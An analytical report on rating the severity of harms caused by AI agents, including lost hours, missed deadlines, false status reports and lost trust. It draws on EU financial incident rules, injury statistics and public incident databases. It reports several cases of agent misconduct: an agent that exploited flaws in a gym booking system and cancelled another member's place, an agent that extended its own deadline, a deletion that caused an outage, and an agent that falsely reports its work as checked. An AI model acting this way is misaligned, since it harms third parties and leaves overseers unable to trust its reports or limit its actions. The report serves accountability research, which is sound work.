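Slack is the spare time before the deadline, and *F* is the amount the team loses by missing it. If *F* is $20,000, missing the deadline by even a minute costs the team more than all the hours lost before it.

This makes average delay a poor guide to the danger. Suppose one agent delays every job by an hour, while another delays one job in ten by ten hours and the rest not at all. Both average one hour. If each job has two hours of slack, the first agent never causes a missed deadline, but the second does on one job in ten, at an average cost of $2,000 per job. *Queue & AI* recommends that studies report the full range of completion times and later rework, because an average can hide the rare long delays that hold up everything else.

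Not all deadlines work like this. A contract may charge a fee for each day of delay, so the cost rises steadily, and an office may grant an extension to anyone who asks. To tell these cases apart, a severity rubric would need to record the delay, the loss, and how much slack the deadline allowed.

Agents can also lose track of a deadline. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five experiments in which agents did research on their own within a time limit. In three of them, after software had automatically shortened the agent's conversation history, the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one. It then extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. This did no harm, because all five agents delivered a draft on time and the researchers relied on separate records. But on a website that stops accepting applications at exactly 5 p.m., an agent that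 was four minutes late could forfeit the whole application. The obvious precaution is to keep the official clock somewhere the agent can't change it.

### Bookings and places in line

The 30-hour outage after the PocketOS deletion shows how much the harm from lost service depends on timing. Citing the founder Jer Crane, TechRound reports that rental customers came to collect vehicles and staff couldn't match them with their bookings. A customer who needed a car that morning could have missed a flight or a job, while someone whose rental started the following week may have lost nothing if the booking survived. These missed pickups resemble missed deliveries, but the reports don't establish what each customer lost.

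The agent that removed a gym member from a waiting list caused a similar but tiny loss. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was trying to book classes for its user when it found security flaws in the gym's booking software that let it book outside the permitted hours and cancel other members' reservations. It removed the member while testing this and couldn't undo the change.

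OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes the same event as an attempt to move the agent's owner up the list. The difference matters a lot when judging the agent's conduct, because a careless test is less alarming than deliberately pushing someone aside. It matters less to the member, who lost the place either way.

How much the member lost depends on their place in line and whether anyone canceled. If they were first and a place opened up, they missed the class because of the agent. If they were tenth and nobody canceled, they lost nothing. Putting them back at the end of the list wouldn't repair the first case, because they would now be behind people they had been ahead of. To tell which case applied, a rater would have to check the class's final attendance before the gym deleted its records.

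### Rare or unrecorded

None of these is a clear case in which an agent made someone miss a filing or an application date. This is weak evidence of how often that happens, because the public collections have no category for missed deadlines. AIAAIC's "opportunity loss" comes closest, but it covers any lost chance, so a search for it would return many unrelated events. BetterUp and JetBrains measured hours and didn't report missed dates.

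Missed deadlines are probably much less common than lost hours, because many jobs have some slack and people can step in when an agent gets stuck. In *Atria Dawn*, participants recalled a difficulty in 588 tasks, and only 1.0% of these difficulties remained unresolved. Human intervention moved 76.0% of the tasks forward. But a difficulty resolved a day too late still counts as resolved, so the resolved cases could include missed deadlines.

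Most missed deadlines probably never reach a public record. The office that receives a late application can't see why it is late, and the applicant may not want to tell a client, an insurer or a reporter that nobody checked the agent's work. In *Mapping the unknown*, Alfi and Cone (2026) of the consulting firm Oxford Economics argue that nobody knows the full cost of AI incidents because there is no consistent way to track it. They also find that companies' public filings describe AI risks in generic terms that reveal little about how often incidents happen or how serious they are. Their proposed framework for financial companies includes both direct and indirect costs, so it could in principle cover a forfeited opportunity, but they haven't yet tested it with people in the industry.

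Missed deadlines are therefore probably both uncommon and badly under-recorded, and current data aren't enough to separate the two effects. A company could easily learn more by adding two questions to a survey like JetBrains', asking whether an agent's mistake had made the employee miss a deadline in the past month and what they had lost as a result.

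## Two older schemes that count time and reputation

Financial firms in the EU must report how long a serious technology failure lasted, what it cost, and whether it hurt their reputation. US statisticians began converting workplace injuries into lost days more than a century ago. Neither scheme was designed for AI agents, but companies have used both long enough to reveal some of the problems with measuring these losses.

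### The EU's thresholds for financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Banks and payment companies already had a similar duty from 2018. A firm must report an incident to its regulator if the incident is "major", and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets six thresholds for deciding this:

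| Criterion | A firm meets the threshold if |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | The incident affects over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, over 30% of the financial counterparts involved, over 10% of average daily transactions by number or value, or any client or counterpart the firm considers especially relevant |
| Duration and downtime | The incident lasts over 24 hours, or a service that supports a critical function is down for over 2 hours |
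| Reputation | Any one of four signs is present |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses exceed €100,000, or probably will |
| Geographic spread | The incident has an impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data losses | Damage to data harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulations, or an intruder gets in and could cause data losses |

An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the thresholds. A malicious intrusion that could cause data losses is enough without a second threshold.

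Duration matters much more here than on the operations scales. Firms measure it from when the incident occurs, even if they discover it later, until they resolve it. If an outage leaves a backlog, the downtime continues until customers have received the delayed service. In February 2025, a storage fault stopped the European payment system T2 for about ten hours and delayed some salaries and pensions. If a bank's outage similarly delayed customers' pay until the next morning, the bank would have to count the night as downtime.

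The four signs of reputational damage are that the media have covered the incident, that different clients have complained repeatedly, that the firm probably can't meet regulatory requirements, and that it will probably lose enough clients to materially affect its business. A compliance officer can check the first two without finding out how anyone feels. The third has little to do with reputation, but it means some missed deadlines count as reputational damage.

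Economic impact includes staff costs, lost revenue, compensation to customers, penalties for breaking contracts, and fees for lawyers and other advisers. It excludes routine maintenance, insurance premiums, and improvements made after the incident. Firms count only their own losses, so a customer's lost time adds nothing to the total unless the firm pays compensation for it. Under the European Banking Authority's official answer *Staff costs*, working time clearly spent on handling an incident counts, even if the firm had already budgeted for it.

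DORA also requires a firm to treat small incidents as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the usual test. Firms check for such patterns every month, although the smallest firms are exempt. Gomez and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for grouping AI incidents.

### What firms reported in the first year

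The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial regulators, published the first results in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, mostly because of their duration or the number of clients and transactions affected. About 16% qualified because of their effect on reputation. Each affected firm files its own report, so one fault at a shared supplier can be counted as dozens of incidents.

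The cost figures are poor. Almost 40% of the reports gave a cost of zero, about 10% gave less than €1,000, and another 15% left the field blank. Zero is hard to believe, because staff time counts as a cost and somebody had to deal with the incident. The European Supervisory Authorities suspect that firms filled in the field incorrectly. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. Even a legal duty to report a loss doesn't guarantee usable data, at least in the first year.

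Banks have complained about the burden and the results. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), a position paper from a European lobby group for banks and other financial firms, proposes abolishing the duration, economic and recurring-incident criteria. The group finds the reputation test subjective and asks, for example, whether a social media post counts as media coverage. It also objects that a broad root cause such as "change management" can link largely unrelated incidents. This problem would be worse with agents, because a root cause such as "the model made something up" could link thousands of unrelated failures.

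A year later, AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) was more moderate about costs. It proposed that firms stop using them to decide whether an incident is major but still include them, except for routine staff costs, in the final report. Waiting until then makes sense because firms often can't know the cost in the first few hours. But leaving out routine staff time would be a mistake for agent incidents, where it may be most of the loss.

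AFME is less convincing on the size of the burden. It says firms file an average of 0.18 reports a month, but that is the regulators' figure for the whole year. It fairly points out that large banks file more than the average suggests, and that staff must also assess many incidents that turn out not to be reportable. The paper doesn't estimate how many hours this takes.

The two sides also disagree about what the reports are for. The regulators found that suppliers and other third parties caused 29% of major incidents, and they want firms to manage this risk better. AFME replies that banks already knew about this risk and that authorities should focus on incidents where they can intervene. A bank may well know its own suppliers' record, but only someone with reports from many firms can see that the same supplier has failed all of them.

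### Days lost per thousand hours

Workplace injury statistics have a simpler unit. A lost-time injury is one that keeps someone away from work, usually for at least a day. Many companies report how many of these occur per million hours worked, which is a frequency rate. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standardization of Industrial Accident Statistics* (1920), a committee of US and Canadian officials argued that frequency alone was misleading, because a bruised thumb and a crushed skull each count as one accident. They added a severity rate:

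severity rate = days lost / thousands of hours worked

The committee considered other units but concluded that nobody could measure suffering in standard units, that compensation for the same injury varied from state to state, and that wages varied by occupation and over time. A month off work, by contrast, indicates the same severity for a lumberman and a locomotive engineer. The same reasoning favors recording hours in agent incidents, since a dollar figure would make a junior employee's lost day look less serious than a senior partner's.

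The committee gave deaths and permanent injuries fixed charges in days, because the worker never returns or returns with a lasting disability. It found that workers killed on the job were about 33 years old on average and assumed that each had lost 20 working years of 300 days, or 6,000 days. Permanent total disability had the same charge. The loss of a hand counted as 3,000 days, sight in one eye as 1,800, and hearing in one ear as 600.

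Suppose a factory's 100 employees each work 2,000 hours a year, or 200,000 hours in total. One employee is off for 14 calendar days and another for 28, which the committee's rule converts to 12 and 24 working days. A third permanently loses the sight in one eye. The severity rate is:

(12 + 24 + 1,800) / 200 = 9.18 days per thousand hours

If the third employee had instead suffered an injury that healed within a day, with no time lost, the severity rate would have been 0.18, which is 51 times lower, even though the number of injuries would be the same.

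The committee admitted that its charges were a matter of judgment. It considered charging 10,000 days for a death at age 20 and 3,000 for one at 50. But most industries in a single state had so few deaths that the victims' ages would have distorted the comparison, so the committee preferred a uniform scale to "meticulous accuracy".

Coleman and Kerkering, in *Measuring mining safety with injury statistics*, trace the 6,000-day charge from this bulletin into later national standards and US mining statistics. They show that in underground metal and nonmetal mines from 2000 to 2004, 22 deaths made up 0.8% of cases but, because of the charge, 65% of all days lost. Weighting deaths this heavily is reasonable if the aim is to prevent them, but a mine could halve its minor injuries and barely change its total. A record of agent failures would have the same problem if one number combined a rare,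 expensive missed deadline with many lost mornings.

### How employers lower the figure

Employers can lower their injury rates by making work safer or by recording fewer injuries. The best evidence of underrecording comes from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), for which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers. Over a third said that company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that would keep an injury off the record but wasn't enough to treat it properly. One described a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until someone certified that first aid was enough.

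Workers also have reasons not to report injuries. In the same survey, 67% of practitioners had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. Half knew of workplaces that rewarded staff for low injury numbers, and over three-quarters thought such programs sometimes led workers to hide injuries. But 72% also thought the programs encouraged people to work safely, so a fall in reported injuries could reflect both safer work and hidden injuries. The survey shows that pressure not to report was common, but it doesn't show how many injuries went unrecorded.

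Audits were unlikely to catch much of this. GAO found that the federal safety agency checked about 250 of roughly 130,000 high-hazard workplaces a year. It checked them around two years after the injuries and didn't always interview workers. Twelve years later, GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) reported that employers had submitted no data for more than half of the workplaces that should have reported.

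Assigning light duties is a subtler method. If a warehouse worker hurts his back and his manager has him answer phones the next day, he hasn't missed a day of work, so the injury doesn't count as a lost-time injury. The worker may be glad to return, and light work may help him recover, so the practice isn't necessarily dishonest. Coleman and Kerkering found that restricted-duty days grew as a share of all days lost in US metal and nonmetal mining between 1983 and 2004. They don't establish why, and better care of injured miners could explain the growth as well as manipulation could.

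The Australian state of Queensland stopped using the lost-time rate as its main guide. Brady's (2019) *Review of all fatal accidents in Queensland mines and quarries* examined two decades of deaths for the state government. Quarry Magazine's *Report shines new light on Queensland site fatalities* quotes his view that lost-time injuries are "prone to manipulation" and measure how companies manage injuries afterwards. The Mining and Energy Union says he recommended a rate based on serious accidents instead, and a minister's letter to Queensland Parliament confirms that the regulator adopted it.

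That change helps prevent serious injuries, but a similar one for agents would again leave out the small losses. A better model for agents is the combined category used by IADC, an association of drilling contractors, which counts cases with restricted work or a transfer together with cases with days away from work. A manager can't lower that figure by moving an injured worker to a desk job.

An office could hide an agent's mistakes in the same way, by booking repairs as ordinary review. The hours people spent on those repairs would then be missing from the incident record. Managers would be most tempted to do this if their bonuses depended on a low figure. Mining Monthly's *Underreporting rife* describes a Queensland report that blamed under-reporting partly on awards for mines with no lost-time injuries, and partly on a long and complicated form.

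### The overnight task under both schemes

Suppose the five people in the overnight task work for a bank and support one of its critical services. If DORA covered the event at all, it would meet the duration threshold, because the trouble began on Thursday night and the team didn't file until Monday. At €100 an hour, the 40 hours cost €4,000. Even with €20,000 of lost revenue from the delayed license, the total is far below the €100,000 threshold.

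The bank might not count all 40 hours. The afternoon's repairs are clearly time spent handling the incident, but the team wasted the morning before anyone knew there was one. The official answer on staff costs doesn't settle whether the morning's 20 hours count. If they don't, the bank could leave out the larger part of the loss when an agent fails without anyone noticing.

Whether the missed deadline counts depends on why the bank was filing. A late application for an optional license costs the bank some revenue. If the document had been a mandatory report to a regulator, the bank would have failed to meet a regulatory requirement, which is one of the four reputational signs. Together with the duration, that would make the incident major even if no client or journalist heard about it.

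The rule on recurring incidents would also help, but only within one firm. If the agent made the same mistake 26 times in six months at one bank, at €4,000 each, the combined cost would exceed €100,000. If 300 banks each had one such failure, none would meet the economic threshold or have repeat incidents to add together, although the total across all the banks would be €1.2 million.

Injury statistics would leave out the overnight task because nobody was hurt, but their method works well for lost time. The agent in the earlier example handles a million tasks a month and fails 300 teams, each of which loses 40 person-hours, so it causes 12 lost hours per thousand tasks. Another agent might fail ten times as often but with only one person-hour lost each time, which comes to 3 hours per thousand tasks. The first agent would look better on a frequency rate, and the second would look better on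 a severity rate.

| Loss | EU financial rules | Injury statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Staff time as a cost to the firm, but not customers' time | Days away from work, if someone is injured |
| Missed deadline | Lost revenue, contract penalties, or failure to meet a regulatory requirement | No entry |
| Fabricated guidance | Only through its effects, if the event counts as an incident | No entry |
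| Eroded trust | Complaints, media coverage or lost clients | No entry |

The EU rules measure trust better than the other scheme because they rely on what clients do, but they cover only trust in the firm. The five employees' loss of confidence in the agent wouldn't count. The month of checking by hand might not count as a cost either, since a bank could call it an improvement made after the incident.

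Fabricated guidance is the hardest loss for either scheme to classify. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. The agent in the overnight task had permission to open both folders, and its status message damaged no files. A bank would probably say that this wasn't a security failure, and so wasn't an incident. The rule on data losses would then not apply, although it includes harm to "the trustworthiness of the source of data", which seems to fit an agent that falsely reports its work as checked.

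False guidance to customers could still count if it led to complaints, but people complain when they discover that an answer was wrong or object to what it said. If a bank's agent invents a fee waiver, customers will complain when the fee appears on their statements. If it wrongly tells them they don't qualify for a refund, many will believe it and never complain, so more convincing falsehoods may leave less evidence.

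The fixed charges used for injuries wouldn't solve this. The committee could estimate how many working years are lost to a death, but a false message might waste a minute or a month, or do no harm at all. A standard charge, such as two hours per message, would be uniform but have little connection to the loss.

### An illustrative record

The following record is an illustration, not an existing standard. It borrows the observable signs and the repeat count from the EU rules and the use of time from injury statistics, and shows how the team might record the overnight task:

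| Field | Entry for the overnight task |
|---|---|
| Hours lost | 40 person-hours: 20 on work based on the wrong exhibits and 20 on starting again |
| Date missed, and what it forfeited | Friday, 5 p.m.; filed three days late; lost a place in the current review round, with a three-month wait for the next |
| People who acted on false guidance | 5 |
| Change in use afterwards | Someone checks all output by hand for a month; hours logged separately |
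| Repeat count | First time for this team; vendor asked about other customers |

The record lists the 40 hours and the three-month wait separately and has no overall severity level, so a large loss in one field can't hide a small one in another. A company that needs a level for alerting staff can still assign one, and it can add up the hours across incidents later.

A team doesn't have to fill in every field at once. Under DORA, firms send a first notice within hours, a fuller report within three days and a final one up to a month after that. Similarly, the team could record the missed date on Friday and the change in use a month later, when it would know whether people had gone back to trusting the agent and whether the extra checking had found anything.

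The vendor would have to define the fault narrowly enough for the repeat count to be meaningful. "Opened a folder from the wrong year" is a better description than "made an error". Some faults never stop completely, and for these ongoing harms Gomez and colleagues suggest raising an alert when the rate rises abnormally above its usual level, as banks do with fraud losses. The usual level would already have to be acceptable, as with an error budget.

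The number of people who acted on false guidance is the hardest field to fill. A team of five in one office can count them easily, but a company whose support agent has sent a false answer to 10,000 customers can find only the recipients in its logs. The logs don't show who believed the answer, and some of those who did may have responded by doing nothing. The company could ask a random sample of 200 recipients. If 30 said they had acted on the answer, it could estimate a total of about 1,500, with a margin of error of roughly 500. The estimate would be less reliable if many people didn't reply, and the company would have to admit the mistake to everyone it asked.

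## How the omissions steer attention, and the case for narrow rubrics

A gap in a severity rubric matters in practice only if people act on the ratings. Incident databases record some failures and miss others, and analysts base their rankings on those records. The rankings may influence what companies report and pay for, and which tests engineers build. The evidence of distortion is strong for the databases and much weaker for the later steps.

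### What gets into the records

Fraud and other deliberate misuse make up the largest share of publicly recorded AI incidents. In the MIT tracker's data from June 2026, Giudici and colleagues count 567 of 1,498 incidents (38%) under malicious actors, 314 (21%) under system failures and limitations, 243 under discrimination and toxicity, and only 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harm. Allmendinger and colleagues find a wider gap in 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, with 43% under malicious actors and 13% under AI system safety.

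The split between misuse and failure depends partly on how incidents are classified, so these figures don't show that people misuse AI two or three times as often as it fails. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) linked 89 of 200 randomly chosen AIID incidents to AI failures, more than to any other cause. Hoffmann counts biased output as a failure and allows several causes per incident, whereas MIT puts discrimination in its own domain and assigns each incident to one domain. MIT also reports that the share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell.

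News coverage distorts the record more than classification does. Mengesha and colleagues list six hurdles between an incident and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI caused it, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. If half the incidents that reached each hurdle cleared it, about 1.6% would reach the database. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads online clears the hurdles easily, but a slow or scattered harm seldom does. Developers have much fuller records of their own systems, but as Ezell and colleagues point out, outsiders can't analyze them.

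A study of incidents involving children suggests that adding categories wouldn't be enough. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 public incidents with a list of harms that included increased workload, productivity loss and erosion of trust in public information, but found no incidents of those three. This is weak evidence about offices because few children work in them. The coders also chose only one individual harm and one wider harm per incident, so they would have left out lost time if the same person had suffered something worse. But the result fits the bias toward acute events in public reporting that Jiao and colleagues describe.

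Researchers can detect some lost time only by comparing the periods before and after a system is adopted. Hoffmann describes an evaluation of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in Chicago. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before the police adopted it, and officers took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. A caller who waited longer would have had no reason to blame AI, and a reporter would have had no single event to write about.

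The public records are therefore a distorted sample of AI failures. No one yet knows how many lost hours and missed deadlines they leave out.

### Counts without a measure of use

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show whether a system was becoming more dangerous. US companies must report certain crashes involving driverless cars, and Mengesha and colleagues find that these reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, although a newspaper could truthfully have reported that crashes had nearly doubled.

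Their framework separates harm from use. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful events to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm (*H*) and exposure (*E*) in two periods and compares them:

change in harm per use = (*H*₂ / *H*₁) / (*E*₂ / *E*₁)

For driverless cars this is about 1.9 / 3.3, or 0.58, a fall of 42%. Under the framework, a harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use isn't falling, and "mitigating" if use is rising and harm per use isn't. If use is falling, the harm is "concentrating" if harm per use rises and "receding" if harm per use also falls. The analyst does not classify a harm when the plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

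Because the inputs are rough, a computer draws many plausible values for each and counts how often each class results. The driverless cars are classed as mitigating in 91% of draws.

The framework also shows how badly a database can track a widespread harm. Mengesha and colleagues used company figures and surveys to estimate that an AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds. The count from the AIID's entries rose from two conversations to at least 10,014, a 5,000-fold increase, mainly because of the composite accounts mentioned earlier.

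Over the same period, the estimated number of conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm tripled, so harm per conversation fell by 44%. The estimates assume that OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots, and the result is "mitigating" in only 59% of draws. But even a large error in these estimates wouldn't explain a 5,000-fold increase.

An agent's vendor could use the same method for lost time by asking how many person-hours customers lose per thousand overnight tasks each quarter. It would have to publish the total as well as the trend, because the class doesn't depend on the size of the harm. For harms too diffuse or private for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from providers instead of incident reports.

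### Whether rankings follow the records

A ranking based only on listed harms can't place an unlisted harm near the top. Giudici and colleagues rank the MIT tracker's ten original harm categories, so lost time doesn't appear in their results. Adding a category for it might not help much, because their method gives high scores to categories in which a few incidents account for most of the severity. If an agent wasted one morning for each of 10,000 teams, every incident would have the same low severity rating and the category would score zero.

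Other rankings depend much less on incident records. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the main security risks of software built on large language models, and organizations use it to decide which risks get a safeguard, a test case or a line in an audit. About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the OWASP project, checked the practitioners' ranking against public incidents in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*.

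The researchers used 6,639 labelled records, of which 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models assigned each record to one of the 20 risks or marked it out of scope. A reviewer then checked 1,200 records to measure how often the labels were right (precision) and how many true cases the models had found (recall). A simplified version of the correction is:

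estimated true cases = labelled cases × precision / recall

The actual model also converts the uncertainty into a range of plausible ranks. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes control of an AI model, to 13% for weaknesses in the stored data that an AI model searches.

The two rankings agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Five risks differed most:

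| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning an agent's persistent memory | 4 | 16 |
| Exploiting an agent's connections to tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Weaponized abuse of a model | 17 | 8 |

The misinformation results are weak evidence that experts neglect fabricated guidance, even though it would belong in that category. Many of the category's incidents are deepfakes and political disinformation, and the reviewer found it hard to separate from two neighboring categories. The statistics are also weakest for this kind of record. Nobody checked the precision of the AIAAIC labels, and for 16 of the 20 risks the model used an assumed recall of about 1%, meaning that the classifier would have found only about 1% of the true cases in AIAAIC. With 50% precision and 1% recall, ten labelled records become an estimated 500.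 Misinformation's second place could therefore depend heavily on the recall assumption.

The researchers marked 2,394 records out of scope, describing them as real harms, such as biased hiring tools, that aren't vulnerabilities in a language model. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 records, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 came from the vulnerability databases. Many of these may simply be software flaws whose descriptions mention AI, so the 2,394 records can't be used as a count of everyday harms that OWASP leaves out.

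Lambros and Wilson call the experts' ranking robust because four language models from 2024 and 2025 didn't improve on the original classifier or reorder the list. This shows that the choice of classifier hardly matters, but it isn't evidence that the experts are right. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that one of the researchers wrote the whole answer key, and they describe the work as exploratory.

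Their blended ranking gives 75% of the weight to the experts and 25% to the incidents, so better incident records would have had a limited effect on it. The list OWASP published in August 2026 puts misinformation seventh.

### What companies report and pay for

Companies seldom report their own incidents to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the filings reported only 33 of them. The filings did mention the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

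Securities law requires a company to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A failure can matter a great deal to the person it affects and still be trivial to a company the size of Amazon. Amazon's filings had already mentioned the type of risk in only 8 of 150 incidents involving its AI systems.

Public concern about AI in general seems to have influenced what companies disclose in their filings more than their own AI incidents did. Companies began to disclose a new type of AI risk on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous year. Almost all 972 came after ChatGPT's release, when AI risks became a common subject.

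It is plausible, but not established, that incident counts distort budgets. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk, and some wanted data on trends to justify spending on governance or security reviews. The interviews show how these people hope to use the data, but not whether incident counts have changed a budget.

Insurers could pass the distortion on through their prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) includes AIID counts in an index that compares incidents with AI use. It warns that public attention increases the number of reports, while routine failures may go unreported as AI becomes ordinary. If the second effect is stronger, as the paper suggests, agents could appear safer as people grow used to their mistakes.

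### What engineers test

Many tests focus on attacks, although most recorded harm has another cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) examines 72 incidents in which agents did harm in real use. In 23 the agent acted on the wrong target, as it did in the overnight task, and in 21 nobody had checked its authority to act. The paper concludes that tests built from attacks measure the dangers researchers demonstrate, which agrees with the comparison between Kumar and colleagues' registry and the InjecAgent tests.

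Like Kumar and colleagues, the paper recommends adding hazards that involve no attacker. It also recommends judging harm by what changed in the agent's environment, so a false status message wouldn't be enough to pass.

Test designers also rarely weight failures by severity, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks. Without weights, a spoiled draft and a deleted database can each count as one failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that test scores don't reliably predict how AI systems behave in real use.

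Severity rubrics may have little to do with this mismatch. *ANCHOR* (2026) notes that people or language models often invent the harmful tasks in agent tests without basing them on any documented harm. Gaps in incident databases can't have shaped a test whose designers never used those databases. *ANCHOR* takes its own tasks from legal cases, which ties them more closely to real harm but tends to leave out minor harms, such as a wasted morning, because few people sue over them.

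Information missing from an incident record can prevent a test. The clearest evidence is that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* tried to recreate reported incidents and failed with 12 of them, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step. However, the missing information was about causes, not about hours or trust.

### One large failure or ten thousand small ones

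Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer database once a year, costing $2 million. It also prepares the wrong documents 10,000 times a year, costing $800 each time.

| | Deleted database | Wrong documents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one event | $2 million | $800 |
| Level of one event on the MIT scale | 3 | 1 |
| Events per year | 1 | 10,000 |
| Yearly total | $2 million | $8 million |

The deletion ranks first by worst single event, but the wrong documents cost more over a year. At these prices, deletions would cost more only if the agent deleted more than four databases a year.

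Ranking by worst event is right when someone has to respond immediately, or when a single loss could do irreparable damage. If the company has $1.5 million in the bank and a steady income, it may be able to absorb about $22,000 a day in small failures and still go bankrupt after one deletion. Ranking by worst event is also right if the deletion might kill someone, because savings on paperwork don't compensate for a death.

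Ranking by yearly total is right when the losses are recoverable and the company is deciding where to spend money on prevention. A $1 million repair that halves the number of wrong documents saves $4 million a year, while spending the same amount to prevent every deletion saves $2 million. But the yearly total is only the most a repair could save. If the first repair prevented just 10% of the wrong documents, it would save $800,000 a year, and the company should fix the deletions first.

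Neither ranking shows whether the agent is improving. If use grows tenfold and the failure rate halves, the agent is more reliable, but it now prepares the wrong documents 50,000 times a year at a cost of $40 million.

The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If customers bear the $800 loss each time, the company's accounts may show only the $2 million deletion.

### The case for narrow rubrics

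An engineer on call at 3 a.m. needs to know whether to get up. If every set of wrong documents raised a top-level alarm, the company would have about 27 alarms a day. Engineers would learn to ignore them and might sleep through the one for the deleted database. A "wake someone" level is useful because it excludes nearly everything else, so adding small losses to it would make the company less safe.

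That is a convincing reason to keep the top level narrow, but a team can still track total losses separately from severity and review them once a month without waking anyone. Mengesha and colleagues similarly classify the trend in a kind of harm without changing any single incident's rating. If the total rises sharply, the team needs only one alert about the trend.

Rare catastrophes also deserve attention regardless of how often they have happened. An incident database has no records of a disaster that hasn't happened yet and few of a new kind of attack. Experts in the OWASP study ranked memory poisoning fourth, although it ranked sixteenth by incidents. Lambros and Wilson argue that experts should lead in ranking such threats because the list is meant to warn people. If officials had to read thousands of reports about a few hours of lost work, they could miss one about a risk of mass deaths.

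A government or company should therefore set aside staff and money for catastrophes, however large the total of small losses becomes. It can still count the small losses elsewhere, and doing so may help prevent large ones, since an agent that opens the wrong folder while assembling exhibits might also choose the wrong folder when deleting files. The 23 wrong-target incidents make this connection plausible, but they don't prove that counting small mistakes would prevent large ones.

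Trust is a harder case because it is difficult to observe. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators often can't tell whether an intangible harm occurred or merely could have. Someone reading a news story can't know how many customers now trust a company less. Two careful raters could choose different severity levels, and the company could reasonably dispute both.

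For a public database, this is a good reason to leave trust out of the severity level. A company has better evidence, such as cancellations and extra checking, though it may not know what caused them. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification of failure causes that marks each entry as known or potential. A company could use the same labels to mark a customer's departure as known and a false message as a potential cause.

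Longer forms could also mean fewer reports. Public databases depend on volunteers, who may give up if a form asks about hours, deadlines and changes in trust. Making fields compulsory can produce unreliable answers, as the improbable zeros in EU banks' cost reports suggest. Managers whose bonuses depend on the figures may hide losses, as some employers hid lost-time injuries. It isn't clear how many AI incident reports an extra question would deter, but the concern is reasonable.

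A random sample, like the one suggested earlier for false answers, avoids much of this burden because most customers don't have to fill in anything. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 customers are sampled, and they put the cost of the wrong documents at $800 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the answers vary) of $1,200. The margin of error for the average is then about 1.96 × 1,200 / √200, or $166. The estimated total is $8 million, give or take $1.7 million, which is precise enough to show that the wrong documents cost more than the deletion.

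Repeated failures don't each need a full report either. The AIID has proposed linking a repeat to an existing incident as a "variant" if both involve the same AI system, the same causes and similar harm. Paeth and colleagues see a growing need for these lightweight links because even a small rate of false answers can affect thousands of people when millions use a product.

The last argument for narrow rubrics is that customers already punish poor quality. If an agent wastes their time, they complain, ask for a refund or switch to another, so the company has a reason to fix the agent even without a rubric. The securities filings offer some support. In 2016–2019, 61% of system failures involved a type of risk missing from companies' filings, but in 2024–2026 only 19% did, which fits the idea that companies worry about failures that cost them money. A regulator who demanded a report on every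 bad draft would duplicate, at greater expense, the pressure that customers already apply.

This works when the person who suffers the loss also chose the product, notices the failure and can stop using it. The colleague who has to correct a bad draft may have had no say in buying the agent, and a caller waiting for the Chicago police can't switch to another force. Companies also tend to focus on how these failures affect them, and the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied often mention only harm to the company.

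Customers can't punish a company for false answers they still believe, and a new buyer can't see how often the agent has misled others. Better records, checked by an outsider, would make competition more effective. Buyers could then compare two agents by the hours their customers lose per thousand tasks.
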